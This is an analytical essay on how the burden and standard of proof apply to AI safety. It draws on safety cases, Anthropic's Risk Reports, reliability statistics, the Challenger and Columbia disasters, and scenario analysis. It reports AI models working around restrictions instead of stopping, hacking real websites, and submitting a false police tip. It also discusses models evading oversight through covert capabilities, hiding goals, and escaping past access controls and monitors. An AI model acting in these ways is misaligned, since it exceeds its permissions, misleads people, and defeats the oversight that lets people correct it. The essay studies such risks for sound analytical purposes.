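Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue more broadly that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the practice behind it. In the AI literature, they say, a developer presents a model as safe because the developer can't find anything wrong with it at deployment. In aerospace, engineers build the argument from the start of the design, and planes are safe to fly because of design decisions rather than because they don't crash during tests.

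Under their approach, a developer would list the hazards before training a model, remove those it could, reduce the others, and keep records until it retired the model. Their example is knowledge about weapons. A developer can't remove all of it from the enormous amount of text used in training. It can use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this works imperfectly, so the developer adds another safety technique, deliberative alignment. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk and side effects such as a model that flatters its users more.

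This seems better than relying on a clean result alone. If 20% of new models are dangerous, a clean result from the weak test, which catches only 30% of dangerous models, leaves a 16% chance that the model is dangerous. If careful development has already cut the share of dangerous models to 5%, the same result leaves a chance of about 4%. The developer would also have some reason, independent of the test, to believe the model is safe.

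But the comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers understand fairly well why a wing stays attached, while nobody understands a large AI model in comparable detail. A developer that filters its training data still has to test whether the filtering worked, so its case still relies partly on a test that found no problem. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from other industries to struggle with AI. The top claim in their example is that the system won't lead to any catastrophe, but the example covers only two hazards, weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment (a model that behaves well while hiding other goals). They chose the two as illustrations, but a real developer would have to argue that its list was complete, which was also the weakest part of the inability argument.

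The charge is also a little harsh on Buhl and colleagues, who say that some safety cases begin before a system exists and change throughout its life. But they mostly discuss deployment, where AI companies make their most visible decisions.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, would rather have companies publish risk reports than safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a criticism of badly done safety cases, or what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety", in which a document merely approves what people have already decided. They see a good safety case as a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

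That answers part of the objection. Collecting evidence and making an argument are compatible, and people can't decide whether to release a model from evidence without an argument. But the Nimrod's safety case came from the British defence industry, which is among the industries where safety cases are best established, so experience with them evidently doesn't stop people from assuming their conclusion. A risk report at least removes one source of pressure, because its author can conclude that the risk is high without failing at the task.

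### Anthropic's change from safety cases to Risk Reports

Anthropic's earlier policy required something much like a safety case. Once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explained how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic decided in early February 2026 that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that point, so the requirement didn't apply. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed it. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also replaced the threshold with a more demanding one.

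The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the idea as a recommendation to the whole industry that a developer whose model crosses certain thresholds make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic doesn't promise to do this regardless of what its competitors do, but it does promise to if it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay development until it had the argument or lost its lead. So Anthropic accepts the full burden of proof only when a delay wouldn't let a rival overtake it.

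The policy does not specify a standard of proof. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

In place of the affirmative case, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the evidence and the company's safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk", which borrows partly from the idea of a risk case. In a 2025 pilot, it explained that it had avoided the term "safety case" because it was describing the risk as it saw it, rather than arguing that it had achieved a level of risk set in advance.

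This resembles Jeffrey's advice that scientists should report a probability and let other people decide what to do, except that Anthropic also makes the decision. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

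### One claim from the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a chain of claims about misalignment. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Misalignment here means roughly that a model reasons in ways a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. It is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of situations, and severe if it could contribute to one of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic examined, such as a model undermining safety research.

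Anthropic gives four reasons. Its experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely, and its experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely. Anthropic also thinks the training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it. Finally, its alignment assessment, which tests how a model behaves, suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.

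The standard of proof is "very unlikely". That might satisfy someone who would restrict a model at a 10% probability of danger, but someone with a 1% threshold would need to know what probability Anthropic meant.

Anthropic makes the argument itself, so it has accepted the burden of producing evidence. But because the misalignment in question is unknown, much of the evidence is that no one has found it. The default is harder to identify. It is to keep using the models, because the policy wouldn't have required Anthropic to stop if the evidence had been inconclusive. Anthropic would instead have had to report a higher risk and explain why it was continuing.

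Four modest lines of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that a model is misaligned in this way, and each line of evidence is three times as likely if the model is fine. If the four lines are independent, the probability falls to about 1%. If a misaligned model that was good at hiding its misalignment would have produced all four, they count as little more than one line of evidence, and the probability falls only to around 25%.

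Anthropic's Claim 1 is meant to rule out that kind of hiding. The claim is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic also lists as limitations of its assessment that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may be more aware of being tested, than it believes.

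Mowshowitz agrees that pervasive misalignment would probably have been noticed, but he doubts some of the reasoning. He notes that during one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. This is a defeater for any step that assumes Anthropic would have noticed a problem. He also rejects the claim that the eight routes are enough. Anthropic chose them and then explained why each was under control, and he thinks this is little evidence about a route that nobody expected.

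Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's claims would have supported "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Weak evidence therefore counted against safety in the rating, but it did not change the company's decision to keep using the models.

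The report also included a correction saying that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). An AI model searched the chats and flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that other unknown gaps were now more likely. That conclusion is right, because an unnoticed failure of one safeguard is evidence about how well the company notices failures in general.

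### Is the change an improvement?

Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, at first disliked the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to release a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A pause would also have been a strong signal to governments and other companies. Williams and Freund doubt that anyone would react as strongly to a report in which Anthropic called the risk too high and went ahead anyway. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable.

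They came to see the change more favourably. The old commitment let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones, so they had never thought a pause very likely. They think it is better for Anthropic to be open about that than to keep a promise it wouldn't follow. Risk Reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and explain why it decided to proceed. No other leading AI company did this in a structured way.

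Anthropic also defended the change by pointing to incentives, and Williams and Freund largely agree with its reasons. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. A strict burden of proof can produce the same pressure that spoiled the Nimrod's safety case if the people who bear the burden also judge whether they have met it. Giving failure less severe consequences can relieve that pressure, but so can having somebody else judge the argument, which doesn't require giving up the burden of proof.

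Williams and Freund say that for now Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". An outside reviewer, METR (2026), has already found that Anthropic didn't adequately support the February report's argument that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR kept that finding in an updated version of its review.

The policy requires a full outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. Other reviews can take place, but on Anthropic's terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed any passage, but did neither.

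## Operating records, incidents and accidents

The people responsible for the Nimrod took its 30 years of flying as a sign that it was safe, and people often argue the same way about AI. Chatbots have been widely used since late 2022 without causing a catastrophe. That record is evidence, and we can estimate how strong it is.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of getting through *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows, look for the value of *p* that would make such a record only 5% likely:

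(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* uses without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who report operations with no complications, provided they have more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster may still have a disaster rate as high as about 3%.

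After 1,000 uses without a failure, a system could still fail as often as 3 times in 1,000. If a regulator wants a failure rate below one in a million, the developer needs about three million uses without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. A system that failed once in 10,000 uses, 100 times too often, would pass a test of 1,000 uses 90% of the time.

The null hypothesis here is that the system is dangerous, meaning that it fails at least once per million uses, and three million uses without a failure are enough to reject it. Someone who presumes safety would start from the null hypothesis that the system fails at most once per million uses. A record without failures cannot count against that hypothesis, whether it covers ten uses or ten million. The fact that nothing terrible has happened yet therefore means little without a count of the times it could have happened.

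The bound is also the worst rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds. For example, if a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail, multiplying the upper bounds on their failure rates assumes that both are about as bad as their records allow.

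### Testing very reliable systems

A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target would take three billion hours of operation without a catastrophic failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single system.

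Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Their null hypothesis was that the software is reliable enough, and their test ends only after a set number of failures, so a more reliable system takes longer to test. The long testing time is a problem whichever null hypothesis the testers choose.

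Engineers had hoped to avoid lengthy testing by having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could confirm the independence by testing. Versions that failed together once in ten million hours would probably not do so in 100 years of testing. In one experiment, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. An AI developer who multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards also assumes that they fail independently.

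Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to show that someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it the same chance of lasting another billion hours, she would have to see it run for a billion hours without failing. If she can test it for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million, she essentially has to believe it is that reliable before she starts.

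For very rare failures, people's conclusions depend mostly on what they thought before they saw the operating record. A well-understood design can be a good reason for confidence, but anyone who relies on it has to defend the design itself, because a clean record adds very little evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought their conclusion still held 20 years later. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then have to trust the simulation. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Where the evidence falls short, they thought society could openly accept a lower standard, as a political decision about risk. That seems more honest than keeping the high standard and pretending to have met it.

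### How far a car must drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

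Harder questions take much longer to answer. The years below are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after a clean record | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
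| The cars are safer, if they really are 20% safer | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

For the last row, Kalra and Paddock's null hypothesis was that the cars are at least as dangerous as human drivers, and they wanted 80% statistical power. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

Injuries are far easier to study than deaths because they are about 70 times as common. The difference between common and rare harms is even greater for AI. A developer can quickly measure how often a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, but can't use the same method to show that the chance of a model contributing to mass death is acceptably low.

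A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, asked why anyone would use only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 275 million miles in less than six months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a good point, but a fleet of that size would probably be carrying the public, so the developer would be releasing the cars before collecting the evidence. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die over the 8.8 billion miles. Society might accept that, since human drivers would have killed about as many, but it can't use the same method to find out how often AI causes extinction.

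### A record of some other system

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, the system stays the same and people keep using it in the same way. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, concedes that these assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculations because they show how little a record would establish even under ideal conditions.

AI companies break the second assumption every time they release a model. Suppose people use a model ten million times a day for 60 days without a catastrophe. If the uses are independent, the upper bound is one catastrophe per 200 million uses. The company then replaces the model, and the new one has no record. The old record is relevant only if the two models are alike in the ways that matter for safety, and Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software. They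 add that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no limit on how much worse the new fault might be.

The company's methods may have a good record even if the model doesn't. Littlewood and Strigini also considered this case. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe releases, the next one has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. Even this figure assumes that the releases are alike, but AI companies try to make each model more capable than the last.

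The way people use AI models has also changed. Many early chatbots only wrote text, but people now let models browse websites and operate computers. Years of harmless conversation are weak evidence that a model will be safe when it can take actions like these.

Independence may be the weakest assumption. If a catastrophe could happen only in unusual circumstances, such as a government deciding to use AI in a war, then millions of ordinary conversations don't count as millions of trials. It might make more sense to count each year as one trial. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials, but the exact formula shows that four years without a catastrophe can reject only an annual probability above about 53%. Rejecting an annual probability of 1% would take about 300 such years. The record since 2022 is therefore evidence against the view that catastrophe was nearly certain each year,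 but it provides almost no evidence about an annual risk of 1%.

### The Challenger launch

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended that NASA not launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and the coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been about 53°F. On that flight, hot gas had leaked past the first of the two O-rings in a joint.

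The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony about the conference call that evening. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had argued that cold rubber would be slower to seal, and compared it to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. Others on the call asked him to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against it.

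Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves for about half an hour. A senior manager asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Boisjoly testified that engineers normally had to show they had enough data to launch. That night, he said, they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching wasn't safe. Lund, who had changed his mind and supported the launch, described the same reversal. He said they had looked for a way to prove the motor wouldn't work and hadn't found one.

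The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them didn't. The engineers had good reason to think that the cold made failure more likely, but they bore the burden of proof and were held to a standard close to certainty. With lives at stake, a much lower probability of failure should have been enough to delay the launch, unless delay would have had extremely serious consequences. NASA did worry about the consequences of delay. The booster project's manager complained that a 53°F limit could mean waiting until April.

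Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle's record couldn't have settled the disagreement. There had been 24 flights without a loss, which puts a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the chance of loss per flight. If the engineers were right, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 79% of the time.

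Feynman also found that people often accepted a risk as safe because earlier flights had succeeded despite it. According to the Presidential Commission, nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When flights came back with damaged O-rings, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

### The Columbia foam strike

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle Columbia 81.9 seconds into its flight. Engineers wanted images of the shuttle in orbit to assess the damage. Managers asked them to show a "mandatory need" for the images but didn't explain how. The managers also asked them to prove that the strike threatened the flight, which the engineers could hardly do without the images. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and its seven crew members died.

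The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the two decisions. In both, managers asked engineers to prove that flying was unsafe, when normally somebody had to prove that it was safe. The engineers lacked data partly because NASA had classified the problems as minor and hadn't paid for proper tests. Before Columbia, NASA had never tested what would happen if this kind of foam hit the front edge of a wing.

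NASA flew 87 missions without a major accident between the Challenger and Columbia disasters. That record was weak evidence that the risk was low, because a shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of loss on each flight would complete 87 flights in a row safely about 42% of the time. Columbia was lost on the 113th shuttle flight, the second to end in disaster. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 113 flights would have been less than one in a million.

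### What two disasters can show

The two cases are good evidence that reversing the burden of proof can contribute to a disaster. The side without the burden can keep the evidence inconclusive if it controls the data, as NASA's managers did when they turned down the request for images. AI developers have similar control over what outside reviewers can see.

We can't learn from the two shuttle disasters alone how often reversing the burden of proof leads to disaster. Investigators looked closely at these flights because they ended badly. To estimate the effect, we would also need to know how often managers reversed the burden and the shuttle returned safely. If they reversed it before half of all flights and this made no difference to the risk, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both losses came from that half.

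A list of accidents leaves out both the risks that ended without harm and the precautions that weren't needed. For six flights in a row before Challenger, a NASA manager waived a launch restriction imposed because of the O-rings, and all six crews returned. NASA also sometimes grounded the shuttle for months over other problems, such as faulty wiring, and nobody knows whether any of those delays prevented a disaster.

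Hindsight also makes the decisions look worse. Feynman compared launching with known faults to Russian roulette, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that nobody at NASA had seen it that way at the time. Each decision had seemed correct on its own. Boisjoly and Lund also knew what had happened when they testified. But they had ended up on opposite sides of the decision and still agreed that the burden of proof had moved, so their account of the reversal is probably right.

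The better argument for putting the burden of proof on people who want to launch is that a mistaken launch can kill the crew, while a mistaken delay usually wastes time and money. That argument would hold even if Challenger and Columbia had landed safely.

### Incidents with AI models

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

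In one case that July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Two months passed before anyone detected and reported the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

One such incident refutes the claim that models under a careful developer's control never behave this way. But we can't use it to estimate how likely a catastrophe is without knowing how many opportunities the models had to behave this way, how many incidents nobody noticed, and how often such an incident could grow into something much worse.

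Even a good count of incidents would leave the risk of catastrophe uncertain. Mowshowitz's figures for unintended internet access are three hacking incidents in 141,006 occasions, or about two per 100,000. None was a catastrophe, so by the rule of three the upper bound on catastrophes is also about two per 100,000 occasions. At that rate, a company would have about 200 catastrophes in ten million occasions. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but this record alone can't rule it out.

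A long record of contained incidents like these can also be read as evidence that society is resilient. A catastrophe would probably require several things to go wrong at once, and in every contained incident one thing went wrong and something else stopped it from getting worse. If there had been 300 comparable incidents and no catastrophe, the upper bound on the share that become catastrophes would be 1%. This would be better evidence than 300 uneventful conversations, because each incident tested the defences. People also learn from incidents, as Anthropic did when it cut off internet access.

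I think this argument is partly right, but it's also close to the one that NASA made about foam and O-rings.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had treated each harmless anomaly as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate such damage, and had then accepted more of it without understanding why it was happening.

Whether a contained failure is reassuring depends on what contained it. For years NASA counted on a second O-ring to seal a joint if the first one failed. In 1982 managers accepted that the second might not work once the pressure in the motor rose, but the shuttle kept flying and returning safely. Those flights were therefore weak evidence that the shuttle could survive the failure of a first O-ring. A contained AI incident is better evidence of resilience if people can identify the safeguard that stopped it and explain why that safeguard would also stop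 a more capable model.

The false police tip does poorly by that standard. It did little harm because it was marked as spam, but it went undiscovered for two months. The incident is some evidence that a police website can handle a false tip, but it gives little reason to think Anthropic would quickly notice a model doing something more dangerous.

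## What a described scenario can prove or refute

An operating record gives little information about a catastrophe that has never happened, so people often argue by describing how one could happen. If someone tells a story in which an AI system kills everybody and a critic finds a step that wouldn't work, the critic has refuted only that story. But even if every step does work, the story may show very little.

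### White ravens

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished universal statements, such as "All ravens are black," from existential ones, such as "There is a white raven." A single white raven would refute the first statement and prove the second. No number of black ravens could prove the first or refute the second, because nobody can look everywhere at every time to rule out a white one.

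Popper later gave a deliberately silly example, the claim that there is a series of Latin couplets that will make the Devil appear if recited in the right way at the right time and place. People could recite couplets for centuries without refuting this. Popper thought that a theory that nothing could refute was unscientific.

"Some route leads from AI to catastrophe" is an existential statement. One sound example would prove it, and showing that ten proposed routes fail would refute only those ten. "No route leads from AI to catastrophe" is a universal statement, so the same example would refute it, but the ten failures wouldn't prove it. A RAND study of human extinction used a universal claim of roughly this kind as its null hypothesis. A worried person who bears the burden of proof has to find one route that works. A developer who has to prove that no route exists can't do so by working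 through a list of scenarios, however long.

People can still have good reasons to believe a universal statement. Physicists don't examine every new design for a perpetual motion machine, because the conservation of energy rules them all out. A comparable argument about AI would identify an obstacle that blocks every route to catastrophe. Studying scenarios might help us find one. If ten scenarios all fail at the same step, that step may be such an obstacle, but we would learn little about an eleventh scenario if each of the ten failed for a different reason.

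A failed search can also make a route less probable without refuting it. How much less depends, as with a capability test, on how likely the search was to find a route if one existed. People may be bad at finding routes that a much more intelligent system would use. But anyone who relies on routes that no human could imagine is making a claim much like Popper's untestable one about the couplets.

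### Predictions without a deadline

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, applies similar logic to computer security. He proves that if someone claims an event will occur but sets no time limit, the claim can be verified but never falsified. Suppose an expert says that somebody will guess your six-character password. If somebody does, the expert was right. If nobody has after ten years, somebody still might. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without trouble, and even that doesn't refute such a prediction.

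"AI will eventually cause a catastrophe" has the same defect. "AI will cause a catastrophe before 2030" doesn't, because the year 2030 will arrive.

Herley shows that nobody can observe that something cannot happen, so it doesn't help to define a system as insecure if something bad *can* happen to it, whether or not it ever does. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that something cannot happen, but only from assumptions about the attacker. A successful attack will expose a wrong assumption that the attacker can't do something, but no observation will correct a wrong assumption that the attacker can. In AI, one escape would refute "this model can't get past our monitors", but no number of guards who resist persuasion would refute "a superintelligence could talk its way past any guard".

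Herley concludes that safeguards accumulate, with no systematic way to rank them, because a new attack can justify a new safeguard but no observation can show that an old one was unnecessary. This should worry people who presume danger, and it is a fair warning about AI rules justified by the claim that a catastrophe will happen without them. But someone who uses the cost-based threshold from earlier can judge a safeguard without that claim, by estimating how much it lowers the probability of danger and comparing that reduction with its cost.

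### Four claims a scenario can support

What a described catastrophe establishes depends on the evidence behind it. The description is not itself an actual counterexample, as a white raven would be to the claim that all ravens are black.

In one scenario, an AI system makes a country's missile-warning system show an attack, and the country launches its own missiles in reply. The weakest claim about this scenario is that it is coherent, meaning that it doesn't contradict itself. Anyone can check that by reading it carefully.

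The stronger claim that a scenario is physically possible needs evidence about the world. We know that a warning system can show an attack that doesn't exist because it happened on November 9, 1979, when a training exercise got into the live system at the North American air defence headquarters and made its computers show a large Soviet attack.

Whether a particular actor could do this is a separate question. We would need to know whether a given AI model could get into military networks that are cut off from the internet, and GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a simulated company network is only indirect evidence about that. The model would probably also have to fool other sensors, since the officers in 1979 checked their satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert.

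Even if a model could do all this, the scenario might not be probable. Its probability also depends on whether the model, or somebody using it, would ever try, and on whether commanders would believe what they saw.

People often argue past each other because one defends a weaker claim than the other attacks. Different starting presumptions make this worse. Someone who presumes safety can accept that a model could cause a catastrophe and still ask for evidence that it is likely to, while someone who presumes danger may think the ability alone justifies safeguards.

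### How detail misleads

A scenario needs detail before anyone can check it, and detail makes a story more believable but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about events in the following year. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension, because it includes the suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

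Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. Every step looks likely, but the chance of all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%

If the 90% figures instead describe each step considered alone, the probability that every step succeeds could be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 90%, if they always succeed or fail together.

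Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make a danger look less likely than it is, because an AI system that wanted to cause harm could try something else when a step failed. If every step had a second method that also worked 90% of the time, independently of the first, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole five-step plan about 95% of the time.

There may also be many different routes. Suppose there are 20 independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is

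1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A critic could go through all 20, truthfully call each one very unlikely, and still be badly wrong about the total.

But the routes may not be independent. Suppose they all require an AI system with hostile goals, there is a 10% chance that such a system exists, and each route has a 10% chance of working if it does. Each route still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 18% to about 9%, because in most cases there is no hostile system to try any of them. Anyone combining the chances of several routes therefore has to ask what the routes have in common.

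### How engineers use scenarios

Safety engineers have for decades described disasters before they happen. They usually start with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, what could cause it and how bad it would be. They then often draw two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that would produce it. An event tree starts with a first failure and works forwards, splitting at each safeguard into one branch where the safeguard works and one where it doesn't.

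Suppose an AI company thinks there is a 10% chance each year that one of its models tries to copy itself to an outside computer. Access controls stop 95% of attempts, and monitors catch 80% of the rest. In the event tree, access controls stop an attempt in 9.5% of years, monitors catch an attempt in 0.4%, and a model escapes in 0.1%.

This is one branch of the fault tree for "the model gets out". Another is that an employee steals the model, which the company thinks has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. The total is about 0.6%, mostly from theft, so the company should probably spend its next dollar on watching employees. But if a model able to get past the access controls could also switch off the monitors, the chance of an escape rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the total to about 1%. Even if all these numbers are rough, the exercise is useful because it shows the company which failures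 matter most.

A fault tree contains only what somebody thought to put in it, and people are bad at noticing what is missing. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed one group of people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. This group thought that "all other problems" would account for about 8% of cases. Another group saw the tree without three of its main branches, including the ignition. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so this group's estimate should have been about 47%. It was only 14%, and experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

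The most famous dispute about completeness concerned nuclear power. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finished the Reactor Safety Study for the US government. The team used event trees and fault trees to study two reactors, and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. According to the study's summary, 100 reactors together were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 or more people in a given year, with a chance of about one in a million.

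Earlier that year, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled several safety systems at once. An analyst could easily leave that sequence out of a tree, and a calculation that treated the safety systems as independent would make it look almost impossible.

In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the use of fault trees and event trees but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, and it said such trees could never be complete in a mathematical sense. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

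Two months later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. So the study was useful for deciding what to control, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable. The commission later used such analyses more widely, and in 1990 it published a new analysis, covering five plants, that dealt much more fully with uncertainty.

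Engineers seldom rely on scenarios alone to show that no danger remains, and Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe can't show that either.

### Hansson's tests for mere possibilities

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) examines what to do when nobody can put even a rough probability on a scenario, using nanotechnology as an example. Critics feared that self-replicating machines might one day replace humanity, and enthusiasts hoped that tiny devices would cure cancer. Nobody knew whether either was feasible. Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for concluding that we should or shouldn't do something merely because it *can* lead to a certain result.

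Such arguments are sometimes good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously listen.

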